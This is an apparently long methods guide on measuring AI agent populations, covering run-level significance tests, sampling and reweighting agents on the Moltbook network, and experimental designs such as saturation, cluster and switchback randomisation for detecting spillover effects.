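These results suggest that adding questions or runs improves an estimate of an average more than adding agents does. The exact ceilings come from small models taking exams, so they can't be carried over to 1,000 agents with a queue, but the exponent β still matters there. If ρ is 0.1 in runs of 20 agents, one run of 1,000 is worth about 10 independent observations when β is 0 and about 26 when β is 0.25. Bertalanič and Fortuna advise running a new pilot for teams of more than 30.

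### Testing whole runs

The evaluator should choose the unit of analysis before seeing any results, because the choice can determine whether a finding is statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues first used individual agents as the unit and later switched to whole runs. In the grant scenario, the p-value for the effect of the briefs alone rose from 0.014 to 0.125, although the estimated effect was the same.

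When the run is the unit of analysis, the evaluator reduces each run to one number, such as the average number of jobs per agent or the share of agents that repeated the false claim. A permutation test then works as it did for focal agents, except that it shuffles the version labels among whole runs. If the evaluator assigned versions to runs at random, the test's p-value is valid however strongly the agents within a run depend on one another.

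The test can't produce a small p-value with few runs. With three runs in each arm, the smallest possible two-sided p is 0.10, as it was for the six focal agents. The minimum is 0.029 with four runs in each arm and 0.008 with five.

Zheng and colleagues reached this limit when they repeated part of their experiment without the software that summarised the copies' conversations into memories. All three conversing runs drifted more than any of the three control runs, and the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.10. A test on individual agents gave 0.00000006 for the same data, which is too small to be credible from six runs. The permutation test can't give a value below 0.10 with so few runs, so its result doesn't mean the effect is weak. A t-test on the six run averages could give a lower value, but it assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which three runs per group are too few to confirm.

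The evaluator can calculate a confidence interval with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole runs at random with replacement and recalculates the result. This also needs a reasonable number of runs. With only three, one resample in nine consists of the same run three times. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters for standard errors that allow for grouping, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8–12% of the time. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the members of each group. In Anglin's simulations, which grouped texts by author, this was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when each author had written a moderate number of texts, but too cautious when each had written only a few.

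### Planning the number of runs

The variance of a run's average can be rewritten as

V = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

An 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% significance level requires about 15.7 × V/δ² runs per arm, plus one or two if that number is small. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. With 20 agents per run, each arm needs about 26 runs, or 520 agents. With 1,000 agents per run, each arm needs about 18 runs, or 18,000 agents. Adding agents to each run reduces only the second term in the brackets.

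Small runs are cheaper, and they are a good choice when deployed agents also work in small groups. If the deployed population is much larger, small runs may give the evaluator a precise estimate for the wrong population. For example, 20 agents may never congest a queue that 1,000 agents would.

SocCogEval shows how many runs such comparisons can require. The run averages that Zheng and colleagues published imply that confirming the gap of 0.23 between conversation and solitary writing in the grant scenario would take about 18 runs per arm. Confirming the gap of 0.20 in the workforce scenario would take about 53 runs per arm, because its run averages varied more. They had eight runs with conversation and five without, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that conversation adds nothing.

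Gaps observed in a small experiment are unreliable, so it is better to plan for the smallest difference that would change the decision and for a higher ρ than a short pilot suggests.

An evaluator who wants to rank several configurations can use a formula from *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. If the intraclass correlation between runs of the same configuration is r, the average of n runs has reliability nr/[1 + (n − 1)r]. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes four runs when r is 0.5 and 16 when it is 0.2.

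### How practice has changed since 2024

Miller brought clustered standard errors into language-model evaluation in 2024. His formula takes the ordinary variance and adds the products of deviations for every pair of scores in the same group, so it needs no separate estimate of ρ. Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP, so the design effect is about 9. The test's 9,622 questions about 588 passages therefore give as much evidence as roughly 1,030 independent questions.

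UK AISI's Inspect evaluation framework now includes this correction. According to *Scoring Metrics*, it can compute clustered standard errors, resample whole clusters and base its intervals on the number of clusters minus one. The evaluator still has to specify the clusters. The guide's example groups questions by category, whereas a population test would need to group agents by run.

Others model the variation explicitly. NIST recommends mixed models, which estimate the variance between and within groups together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that such a model gives the same correction as Miller's formula when its assumptions hold. But the model uses a single between-group variance for all groups, so it would describe a population poorly if agents were strongly correlated only in the runs where a rumour took off. For small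 samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues against clustered standard errors too and proposes a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model.

Researchers who simulate agent populations have been slower to adopt repeated runs, largely because each run is expensive. *SocioVerse2* (2026) reports three runs per language model for its classic simulations. It reports one run for each of its three economic forecasts because repeating them would exceed a typical research budget. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work, and reports 30 simulations of a month on a technology forum, each with a different random seed. If run averages vary by the same amount in both cases, a 95% confidence interval from 30 runs is less than a sixth as wide as one from three.

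## Sampling agents from a deployed network

A deployed population runs only once, unlike a test population, which an evaluator can run 30 times. When it is too large to examine in full, as it often is, the evaluator has to judge it from a sample of its agents. A good sample can show how many agents repeated a false claim this week, but measuring how much that number varies still takes repeated runs.

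Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 and gave researchers a large deployed population of AI agents to study. The agents write the posts and comments, and the site is designed so that humans can only watch. Several research groups have collected its public data. Their findings differ a good deal, partly because they defined agents and connections differently and started from different lists of agents.

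### What counts as an agent

An agent could be an account, a running instance of a program, a model, or everything that one operator runs. Suppose one operator runs 500 accounts that all repeat a false claim, and 500 other operators each run one account that doesn't. Half of the accounts repeat the claim, but only one operator in 501 does. The share of accounts describes what readers see, while the share of operators describes how common the problem is among those who would have to fix it.

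Moltbook had the same kind of imbalance. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found its claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to roughly 17,000 human accounts, or about 88 agents per account.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts each running instance as an agent because each has its own context. The instance is the natural unit for studying why an agent acted as it did. Correlated failures are more naturally studied by model, but outsiders can rarely observe which model an agent runs on. For example, the Moltbook profiles used in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) give only a self-reported model.

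Some accounts may not be autonomous agents, because a person is telling them what to post. Li tried to identify these accounts from the timing of their posts. Agents built on OpenClaw, the open-source software behind Moltbook's agents, wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so their posts should be evenly spaced. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified the 15.3% of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced.

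Irregular timing is weak evidence of human influence, since an agent may post when it finds something to respond to. Li's main check uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But unless the calculation left out the shutdown, the gap itself would make a regular schedule look irregular. An account that made ten posts exactly four hours apart, except for one 44-hour gap, would have a ratio of about 1.5 and count as human-influenced. Li's account also has the site offline from 1 to 3 February, but *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) recorded 7,899 posts on 2 February, more than on any other day in its data.

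The 54.8% is therefore a rough figure, and it covers less than a fifth of the 55,932 accounts in Li's data. Li's evidence of mass-produced activity is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to within a second, and their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. An evaluator who can't tell which accounts people control can still report results with and without the suspicious ones. (Estimating the effect of a treatment in such a mixed population takes further assumptions.)

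### What counts as a connection

Price and colleagues built two networks from one crawl of Moltbook's first 12 days. In the first, a connection ran from each agent to the agents whose posts it had commented on, which gave 14,067 agents and about 108,500 connected pairs. In the second, a connection joined any two agents that had posted in the same community, which gave 10,191 agents and about 32 million connected pairs. That is about 62% of all possible pairs, mainly because so many agents had posted in one general-purpose community.

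The definition also affects reciprocity, the share of connections that the other agent returns. In the comment network, Price and colleagues found a reciprocity of 1.0%. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found 19.7% in data from the first three and a half days. Holtz cites rates of 30–70% in some human online networks.

Much of the gap may come from post authors' replies to the agents that commented. Price and colleagues' network omits these replies because they could collect only comments made directly on a post. Holtz included replies to comments, which made up only about 7% of the 115,031 comments, or roughly 8,000. Even so, post authors' replies could account for most of the roughly 6,900 pairs of agents in Holtz's network that replied to each other. The studies also covered different periods, and Price and colleagues received at most 100 comments per post, compared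 with 1,000 for Holtz.

Both studies support the view that attention on Moltbook is mostly one-way. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in data through the end of July. But an evaluator who used the 1.0% figure to predict how often agents answer one another could be wrong by a factor of 20.

Studies seem to contradict each other on clustering, which is how often two contacts of the same agent are also connected to each other. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports low clustering and long paths between agents. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, report more clustering than in nearly all their comparison human networks.

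Holtz's data show how the same network can appear to have both high and low clustering. Clustering was 0.470 when averaged over agents, but 0.043 when calculated across all pairs of contacts. An agent with 1,000 contacts contributes almost 500,000 of those pairs and an agent with two contacts contributes one, so the lower figure mostly describes the agents with the most contacts. The method of averaging can't be the full explanation, however, because the formula Hou and Ji give also counts across all pairs.

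Whether Moltbook looks fragmented depends on similar choices. *MoltGraph* (2026) describes dense neighbourhoods inside an almost fully connected network. Price and colleagues removed every community with more than 100 members from their co-posting network, which left 804 agents in 99 tightly knit groups.

None of these networks records what agents read. If an agent reads a false claim on Moltbook and repeats it in an email to its user, the network shows no connection. An evaluator should first identify how the outcome could spread between agents, such as through messages they read or a job queue they share, and then check how much of that route the available data cover.

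### Which list to sample from

Every agent needs some chance of entering the sample, called its inclusion probability. If this probability is small but known, the evaluator can correct for it by giving that agent more weight. Weighting can't correct for agents that have no chance of being selected because they aren't on the list used for sampling.

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. Price and colleagues crawled the site and found 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented by 8 February, about 1% as many. Many of the remaining accounts had probably done nothing, but some may have been reading, and the crawl missed some that had posted or commented. The crawl collected 20,040 posts from 12 days, while Li's data contain 226,938 from 14. Two extra days can't plausibly explain an elevenfold difference, so the crawl seems to have missed most posts. Price and colleagues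 acknowledge that it could miss content in busy periods, and they say their results apply to the observable active core.

Even a nearly complete record can give a misleading list of agents. Di Ciocco and colleagues counted 183,565 accounts that had posted or commented by the end of July, but only 45,507 of them had commented. A list of commenters would omit three-quarters of the active accounts. *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026) sampled posts with between 5 and 150 comments from 15 busy communities. It rightly limits its conclusions to active discussions, because the sample excluded posts that nobody answered.

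The sample also depends on when the list of accounts is compiled. In Price and colleagues' data, half of the accounts made their first and last contributions less than two and a half minutes apart, while 23.6% remained active for at least a day. A list of accounts active in a particular hour would therefore heavily over-represent long-lived accounts. Li's estimate of the share of autonomous agents also depended on the period, at 9.2% during the peak before the shutdown and 47.9% in the burst after the restart.

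### Ways to draw the sample

An evaluator who has a complete list of the agents in a network can draw a sample at random, but may otherwise have to find agents through their connections to each other.

| Method | What it preserves | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at random | Rates per agent | Breaks up the network, since few sampled agents are connected to each other |
| Connections at random | Rates per connection | Over-selects agents with many connections |
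| Agents at random, each with all its neighbours | Each chosen agent's degree and surroundings | The neighbours have more connections than average |
| Whole groups | Connections and joint outcomes inside each group | Cuts connections between groups and leaves few independent units |
| Snowball: everyone connected to a few starting agents, then everyone connected to those | The structure around the starting agents | Depends on where it starts, usually with unknown inclusion probabilities |
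| Random walk: one random neighbour at a time | Rates per connection, if the network is connected and its connections run both ways | Over-selects agents with many connections, and successive agents tend to be alike |

Sampling agents at random removes connections faster than it removes agents. If the evaluator keeps 10% of agents, only about 1% of connections survive, because both agents in a connection must be sampled. About 0.1% of triangles, in which three agents are all connected to each other, survive. The sampled agents therefore appear to have, on average, a tenth of their real connections.

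Some network measures can still be estimated from a random sample of agents. Hou and Ji estimated how common each possible pattern of connections among three agents was, using a random 5,000 of their 17,417 agents to save computing time. Only about 2.4% of all trios had every member in the sample, but each trio had the same chance of being included, so the proportions of the different patterns were right on average.

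To measure how an agent behaves when half its neighbours repeat a claim, the evaluator needs to sample the agent and all its neighbours. The result describes only the central agent. Averaging over the neighbours as well would introduce the over-selection shown in the table.

Sampling whole groups is best for outcomes that exist only at the group level, provided that most contact stays inside the groups. Whether it does on Moltbook again depends on which network is used. When Price and colleagues used an algorithm to divide the agents into communities, 35.2% of connections in the co-posting network crossed a community boundary (after they removed the weakest 90%), compared with 69.6% in the comment network. An evaluator who sampled whole communities from the comment network would therefore cut most of the connections that the sampling was meant to preserve.

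### Why crawls find well-connected agents

Suppose that in the example population of 1,000 agents, 900 have 2 connections and 100 have 20, so the average agent has 3.8. A researcher who picks a connection at random and follows it to a random end will reach one of the 100 busy agents more than half the time, because those agents hold 2,000 of the 3,800 ends. Agents sampled this way have 11.5 connections on average, about three times the population average.

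This is the friendship paradox, which the sociologist Scott Feld described in 1991: on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. For any network, the average degree at the end of a random connection is

average degree + (variance of degree / average degree)

The two averages are equal only if every agent has the same degree. A crawler that follows connections finds agents in the same way, so it reaches those with many connections more often.

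Where connections have a direction, the crawler's route determines which highly connected agents it finds. A crawler that goes from posts to the agents commenting on them will over-select prolific commenters, while one that goes from commenters to the authors they comment on will over-select popular authors. Price and colleagues ranked Moltbook agents by how actively they commented on others and by how much attention their own posts attracted, and the two top-20 lists had no agent in common.

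A long random walk visits agents in proportion to their number of connections, which biases the result when well-connected agents behave differently from the rest. Suppose a network has 900 agents with 2 connections, 10% of which repeat a false claim, and 100 agents with 20 connections, 40% of which repeat it. Then 90 + 40 = 130 of the 1,000 agents repeat the claim, so the true rate is 13%. Out of 380 visits, about 180 are to agents with 2 connections and 200 are to agents with 20. About 18 of the 180 visits and 80 of the 200 are to agents that repeat the claim, so the estimate from the walk is 98 out of 380, or about 26%.

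The evaluator corrects this by dividing each visit by the agent's degree. The 180 visits then count as 180/2 = 90 and the 200 visits as 200/20 = 10, for a total of 100. The visits to agents that repeat the claim count as 18/2 + 80/20 = 13, so the corrected rate is 13%.

The 26% is also correct, but as a rate per connection. It is the chance that an agent repeats the claim if we pick a connection at random and then pick one of the two agents it joins at random.

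### Weighting by inclusion probability

Dividing by degree is a special case of a general method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. If agent i has outcome y_i and inclusion probability π_i, the estimated average for a population of N agents is

(1/N) Σ y_i/π_i

where the sum runs over the sampled agents. An agent with a 1% chance of inclusion stands for 100 agents like itself.

In a crawl, the evaluator often knows neither N nor the exact probabilities, only that they are proportional to degree d_i. Erik Volz and Douglas Heckathorn's 2008 estimator needs nothing more:

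Σ (y_i/d_i) / Σ (1/d_i)

Respondent-driven sampling is a way to survey people who appear on no list, such as those who inject drugs. Researchers recruit a few people, give them coupons to pass to acquaintances, and pay them for taking part and for each person they recruit. *On the impossibility of constructing good population mean estimators*, a 2012 paper, points out that the main estimators for such surveys can all be viewed as versions of the Horvitz–Thompson method.

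Volz and Heckathorn treat the chain of coupons as a random walk. *Random Walks on Directed Networks* (2013) and *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009) list the assumptions this requires:

- The network is connected, and every connection runs both ways.
- Each participant recruits one contact, chosen at random.
- The same person can take part more than once.
- Participants report their degree accurately.
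- The chain is long enough for its starting point not to matter.

*Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012) says that these assumptions rarely hold in practice, partly because people tend to recruit close friends. A software crawler can meet them more closely than a health survey can, because it can choose neighbours at random, return to the same agent and walk for as long as the evaluator likes.

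The corrected rate can still be wrong. If the data source shows only 10 connections for the agents that have 20, but the walk still visits them according to their true degree, the corrected rate becomes 15.5%. If instead the population includes another 500 agents with no connections, none of which repeats the claim, the true rate is 8.7%, but the corrected rate is still 13% because the walk never reaches them.

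Weighting by degree can also overcorrect. If the crawler never visits an agent twice and the sample is a large part of the population, it runs out of busy agents, so they are no longer overrepresented. If it visits all 1,000 agents once, a plain average is exactly right, but dividing by degree gives 10.3%. *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (2010) offers an estimator for sampling without repeat visits.

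One-way connections are the most serious problem on Moltbook. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) found that 99.9% of agents belonged to one connected network if the direction of comments was ignored, but only 33.5% belonged to the largest set in which every agent could reach every other by following that direction. A walk that follows direction can leave this set and be unable to return, and a simple count of an agent's connections no longer predicts how often the walk visits it. If the crawler can look up both the comments an agent wrote and those it received, it should ignore direction and count both towards the agent's degree.

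### How much a network sample is worth

A corrected estimate can be right on average and still vary widely. In the example, weighting alone gives a design effect of about 1.4, because a few agents with low degree carry much of the total weight. Successive visits also give similar results, since connected agents may have heard the claim from one another. If the correlation between weighted results is λ for consecutive visits, λ² for visits two steps apart, and so on, a long walk's variance grows by a further factor of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). With λ at 0.8 this factor is 9, so a walk of 1,000 visits would be only as precise as a sample of about 78 independently chosen agents.

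Branching chains can be worse. *Reducing Seed Bias in Respondent-Driven Sampling by Estimating Block Transition Probabilities* (2018) notes that the variance of the Volz–Heckathorn estimator may shrink more slowly than 1/n. If every participant recruits two others, this happens when λ exceeds about 0.71, because new recruits then share too much of their recruitment history.

Survey planners have often assumed smaller design effects. *Our health counts*, a health survey of Inuit adults in Ottawa, began with eight people and assumed a design effect of 2, citing Matthew Salganik. In 2010, Sharad Goel and Salganik simulated respondent-driven sampling on populations whose networks they knew. Even when the method's assumptions held, they found design effects much larger than 2 and confidence intervals that were too narrow.

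A better interval has to reflect the chains. The tree bootstrap does this by resampling each participant's recruits, then those recruits' recruits, and so on. *Consistency for the tree bootstrap in respondent-driven sampling* (Green, McCormick and Raftery, 2020) proves that this method becomes accurate in large samples when everyone recruits the same number of people. An evaluator of AI agents can also start many separate walks in different places and measure how much their results differ. If a complete list of agents exists, drawing from it at random is better than crawling because it avoids the problem.

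### A few very busy accounts

A plain random draw can miss the few agents that matter far more than the rest. Sodano and colleagues analysed 39,924 Moltbook accounts and 1.5 million comments. Accounts received comments from 14.4 others on average, with a median of 6 and a maximum of 1,031. The number of comments each account wrote was even more uneven. The median was one, but a single account wrote 120,969, about 8% of the total.

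They also identified a core of 343 agents, 0.9% of the network, each with at least 102 connections to others in the core. However, the core and periphery are not cleanly divided, as the network scored only about 0.11 for its fit to an ideal core and periphery, on a measure that normally runs up to 1. *MoltGraph* found that the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement but, depending on which of three networks the researchers used, between 46% and 65% of betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between others.

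A random sample of 100 agents from the network of Sodano and colleagues would contain no core agents about 42% of the time. The evaluator can avoid this by sampling the core separately, for example taking all 343 core agents and a random 500 of the other 39,535. In the average, each core agent then has a weight of 1 and each of the other sampled agents has a weight of 79. This measures the core precisely without letting it dominate the average.

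Sodano and colleagues then removed agents to see whether the network stayed connected. When they removed a random 20%, the largest connected group kept 78% of its original size, so nearly all the remaining agents were still connected. Removing the 20% that had received comments from the most agents reduced the group to 49% of its original size, and removing the 20% that had commented on the most agents reduced it to 15%. Removing only the top 1% of commenters reduced it to 75%.

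They conclude that the network is fragile because it depends on a small minority of agents. That is true of the network of comments, but it may tell us little about how information flows. Li found that four accounts wrote nearly a third of comments, so many agents may have been connected to the rest only because a spamming account had commented on their posts. Removing that account would disconnect them in the comment network without depriving them of anything they used. Counts of connections also can't show whether Moltbook agents influence one another at all.

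The removal experiment also implies that deleting even a few suspected spam accounts before the analysis can change the shape of the whole network, so the evaluator should publish the results with and without those accounts.

### What one operator can observe

Researchers could study Moltbook because its posts are public, but most operators see much less. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 and found that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents, though agents working for different people could meet through shared documents, calendars and code. When agents from different organisations interact, each organisation's logs and monitoring normally cover only its own systems, and neither can inspect the other's agents. Reid and colleagues call one result a population-scale monitoring gap, in which an operator sees its own agents fully but not the wider pattern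 they may be part of.

Suppose an operator runs 100 of the 1,000 example agents and connections form at random. About 19% of all connections involve at least one of its agents, but only about 1% have its agents at both ends. The operator therefore sees only one side of almost every connection it observes.

An operator's sample of outside agents has the same bias as a crawl. The operator's agents meet outside agents through connections, so they meet those with many connections too often. If the operator records at each contact whether the outside agent repeats the false claim, it will find a rate of about 26% instead of 13%. It can't correct for this by dividing by degree, because it doesn't know how many other agents each outside agent deals with.

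Asking the other agents for their degree is risky if they have a reason to lie. One operator can also pose as many different operators, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent's identity to an accountable person or organisation, but they point out that nobody on the open internet has the authority to make every operator take part.

Shared identities would let operators count the agents that appear in more than one operator's records and use that overlap to estimate the size of the population. Suppose one operator's agents have dealt with 300 outside agents and another's with 200, and 60 appear on both lists. If the lists were independent random samples, the population would contain about 300 × 200/60 = 1,000 agents. But busy agents are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

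A platform that hosts all the agents can see far more than any one operator, but it may still not have access to their models, prompts and private memory. Di Ciocco and colleagues generally didn't know these details for the Moltbook accounts they studied. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing an environment agree to share monitoring data and test their agents together. Where that isn't possible, an operator can test its agents against invented counterparties, which may be copies of its own agent, though Reid and colleagues consider this less valid than joint testing. Copies are particularly poor for studying correlated failure, because they may fail together more often than the mixture of agents that the operator's agents will meet in deployment.

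## Designing experiments that reveal spillover

A sample can show how many deployed agents repeat a false claim, but not what would happen if all of them moved to a new model version. To find that out, the evaluator has to control which agents get the new version. Upgrading a random half of one population reveals little about spillover, because every agent then has a similar mix of old and new versions around it. To detect spillover, the evaluator needs some agents to work among many upgraded agents and others among few. The evaluator can do this by varying the share of upgraded agents across copies of the population, groups, parts of a network or periods of time.

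### Running copies of the whole population

Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, describe the ideal comparison as one between parallel universes. Everyone has the treatment in one universe and nobody has it in the other. Nobody can put the users of a social network in both, but software agents come close to allowing it:

1. Save the population's starting state, including prompts, memories, files, connections and pending jobs.
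2. Make several copies, each with its own queue and storage.
3. Choose at random which copies run the new version throughout and which run the old one.
4. Run every copy for the same time and reduce each to one number.

In one version of the example, an upgrade adds 2 jobs a day to an agent's output, but congestion from a full rollout removes 5. Copies of the population with the old agents would average 10 jobs per agent, and copies with the upgraded agents would average 7, which gives the total effect of −3 directly. The comparison covers every route by which the upgrade affects output within a copy, including routes nobody anticipated, so the evaluator doesn't need an exposure mapping or even a list of who talks to whom. The method also works for outcomes that only a whole population has, such as a market price.

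Copies can also run with only a share of the agents upgraded. If the queue worked until 60% of agents had the new version and then failed, copies at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% would show the drop between 50% and 75%. Comparing the two versions within a partly upgraded copy gives the direct effect at that share.

Starting one old and one new copy from the same saved state makes the comparison more precise, because the two share whatever was unusual about that state. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is half what it would be for unrelated copies. The evaluator still needs several starting states, since an upgrade might help a population with an empty queue and harm one with a backlog.

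The copies must not affect one another, and separate storage may not be enough to prevent this. Copies that call the same hosted model share its rate limits, so a copy whose agents send twice as many requests could slow down another copy. A copy also contains only what the evaluator can reproduce, so customers and other companies' agents usually need stand-ins.

### Giving separate groups different treated shares

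Suppose the evaluator can't copy the population, but the 1,000 agents work in 20 offices of 50. Each office has its own queue, and agents never deal with those in other offices. Hudgens and Halloran's two-stage design, also called a randomised saturation design, then works as follows:

1. Assign ten offices at random to a treated share of 20% and ten to a share of 80%.
2. Within each office, choose at random which agents to upgrade, 10 in the first set of offices and 40 in the second.

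With the same formula for output, the average numbers of jobs would be approximately:

| | Offices at 20% | Offices at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the new version | 11 | 8 |
| Agents with the old version | 9 | 6 |
| All agents | 9.4 | 7.6 |

The difference between versions within an office is the direct effect, +2. Agents on the old version complete 3 fewer jobs in the offices at 80% than in those at 20%, which is the spillover effect between those shares. The overall effect of going from 20% to 80% is −1.8. To estimate the −3 effect of a full rollout, the evaluator has to assume that the effect is linear or add offices at 0% and 100%. Those offices measure the total effect but don't allow the versions to be compared under the same congestion.

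*Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes the two-stage design as a compromise between two simpler ones. If every office has the same share treated, the design becomes an ordinary experiment repeated in each office. If the only shares are 0% and 100%, it becomes an experiment on whole offices.

The evaluator doesn't have to know who influences whom inside an office. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains that the design estimates averages over the many possible patterns of treatment within a group, without specifying how any of them might cause spillover. However, the design does require that groups don't affect each other. If agents in a congested office could send jobs to a quieter one, output in the offices at 20% would fall too, and the experiment would understate the harm.

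*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, used this design with villages as the groups. The researchers randomly assigned each village a dosage, the share of its households to treat, and then picked the households. They measured the total effect by comparing treated households with households in control villages, and the direct effect by comparing treated households with untreated ones in the same village. They measured spillover using the untreated households in treated villages.

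Researchers disagree about whether the first stage is necessary. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that any random assignment can identify spillover if every possible treatment pattern has some chance of occurring. This is right in principle, but some patterns may be very unlikely. If the evaluator tossed a coin for each agent in an office of 50, the treated share would nearly always fall between 36% and 64%, and would reach 80% only about once in 84,000 tries. In a group of four, every agent would get the new version about once in 16 tries, so coin tosses would be enough.

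They also disagree about how practical the design is. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) found convincing evidence of spillover from a large programme to improve attendance, and it calls such experiments increasingly common. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* says that they are rarely conducted or justified. Part of the difficulty is finding enough separate groups of people, which an evaluator can avoid by building separate offices of agents. However, the spillover estimate still rests on 20 offices, so it is usually much less precise than the estimate of the direct effect, which compares agents in the same office.

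Many networks do not divide naturally into separate groups. If each agent might be affected only by its neighbours, the sets of neighbours overlap, so an experimenter cannot choose the treated share of each set independently. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* gives this as a reason why two-stage designs may be infeasible among people who use drugs.

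### Randomising clusters of a network

Graph cluster randomisation divides a network into clusters even where it has no clean divisions. The experimenter randomly assigns each cluster one of two versions, which all its agents receive. Agents deep inside a cluster experience something close to a full rollout, or to no rollout, while those near its edge have neighbours on both versions.

Ugander and colleagues call an agent "network exposed" to a treatment if it responds as it would if everyone had the treatment. The experimenter must decide what counts. The strictest of their simple rules is that the agent and all its neighbours have the new version. For an agent with ten neighbours and a separate coin toss for each agent, the probability is

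(1/2)¹¹ = 1/2,048

In a population of 1,000 such agents, the evaluator would expect fewer than one to meet the rule. If each agent and all its neighbours fall within two clusters, only two coin flips matter and the probability is (1/2)² = 1/4, so about 250 agents would meet it. Another 250 or so would have the old version along with all their neighbours, so the evaluator could compare the two groups.

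It also helps to use a looser rule, such as counting an agent if it and at least eight of its ten neighbours have the new version. Under individual coin tosses, the chance of this is about 1 in 37. But an agent with two neighbours on the old version may behave slightly differently than it would in a full rollout, so the looser rule can add bias.

Well-connected agents remain a problem under either rule. An agent with contacts in 20 clusters has less than a one-in-a-million chance of full exposure. Ugander and colleagues prove that with individual randomisation, the variance of the estimated effect can grow exponentially with the number of contacts. With suitable clusters it grows only linearly, as long as the number of agents within reach doesn't rise too sharply with each extra step through the network. A hub connected to everyone breaks that condition, because an agent whose only contact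 is the hub can reach the whole population in two steps.

### How large to make the clusters

With larger clusters, more agents have neighbours that all run the same version, but there are fewer independent units. Ugander and colleagues calculated the variance for a ring in which each agent is affected only by itself and the agents on either side. Compared with individual randomisation, clusters of three, the size of an agent's neighbourhood, reduced the variance by 36%. Clusters of ten gave almost no reduction, and clusters of 20 increased it by 63%.

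The estimate in that example was unbiased because the exposure rule was exactly right and only agents that met it were used. A simple comparison of all upgraded agents with all the others is biased when connections cross between clusters. In the earlier example, an upgrade adds 2 jobs directly and up to 1 more through messages, so the total effect is 3 if we ignore the queue for now. The table uses invented figures for the share of contacts inside each cluster, and assumes that output has a standard deviation of 3 jobs and a correlation of 0.05 within clusters. The last column combines bias and random error as the square root of the sum of their squares.

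| Agents per cluster | Clusters | Contacts inside cluster | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 2.0 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 40% | 2.4 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 20 | 70% | 2.7 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 250 | 4 | 90% | 2.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Clusters of 50 do best here. In a larger population with the same structure, the random error would shrink but the bias would not, so the best cluster size would be larger. The design in the last row also has too few clusters for a useful permutation test. Two clusters per version allow only six assignments, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 1/3.

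Real clusters are rarely good enough to remove all the bias. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander found in 2017 simulations that clustering can still greatly reduce it, according to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025). Holtz and colleagues also prove that clustering never increases the bias of a simple comparison if effects add up linearly, all direct effects have the same sign, and all spillovers share a sign, which may differ from that of the direct effects.

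The example population no longer meets the last condition once the queue is added back, because upgraded contacts help an agent while upgraded strangers slow it down. The total effect is then 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. Randomising individual agents would give an estimate of about +2, and randomising perfect message clusters would give about +3. Clustering would move the estimate further from the total effect because it captures the helpful messages but not the congestion.

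### Switching the whole system back and forth

When agents share a queue, the evaluator needs a comparison in which they all change version together. In a switchback experiment, the evaluator divides time into blocks and tosses a coin for each block to decide whether every agent runs the new version or the old one. The difference between the average outcomes in the two sets of blocks estimates the new version's total effect, including congestion, from a single population.

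The main threat is carryover, in which one block's treatment affects the next block's results. Suppose each coin toss sets the version for four hours, and the queue takes two hours to reflect a switch. When a block on the new version follows one on the old, its first two hours still run at the old rate of 10 jobs a day. On average, the new version would appear to produce 7.75 jobs a day and the old version 9.25, an estimated effect of −1.5 instead of the true −3. If the evaluator strictly alternated the versions, both would average 8.5 and the estimated effect would be zero.

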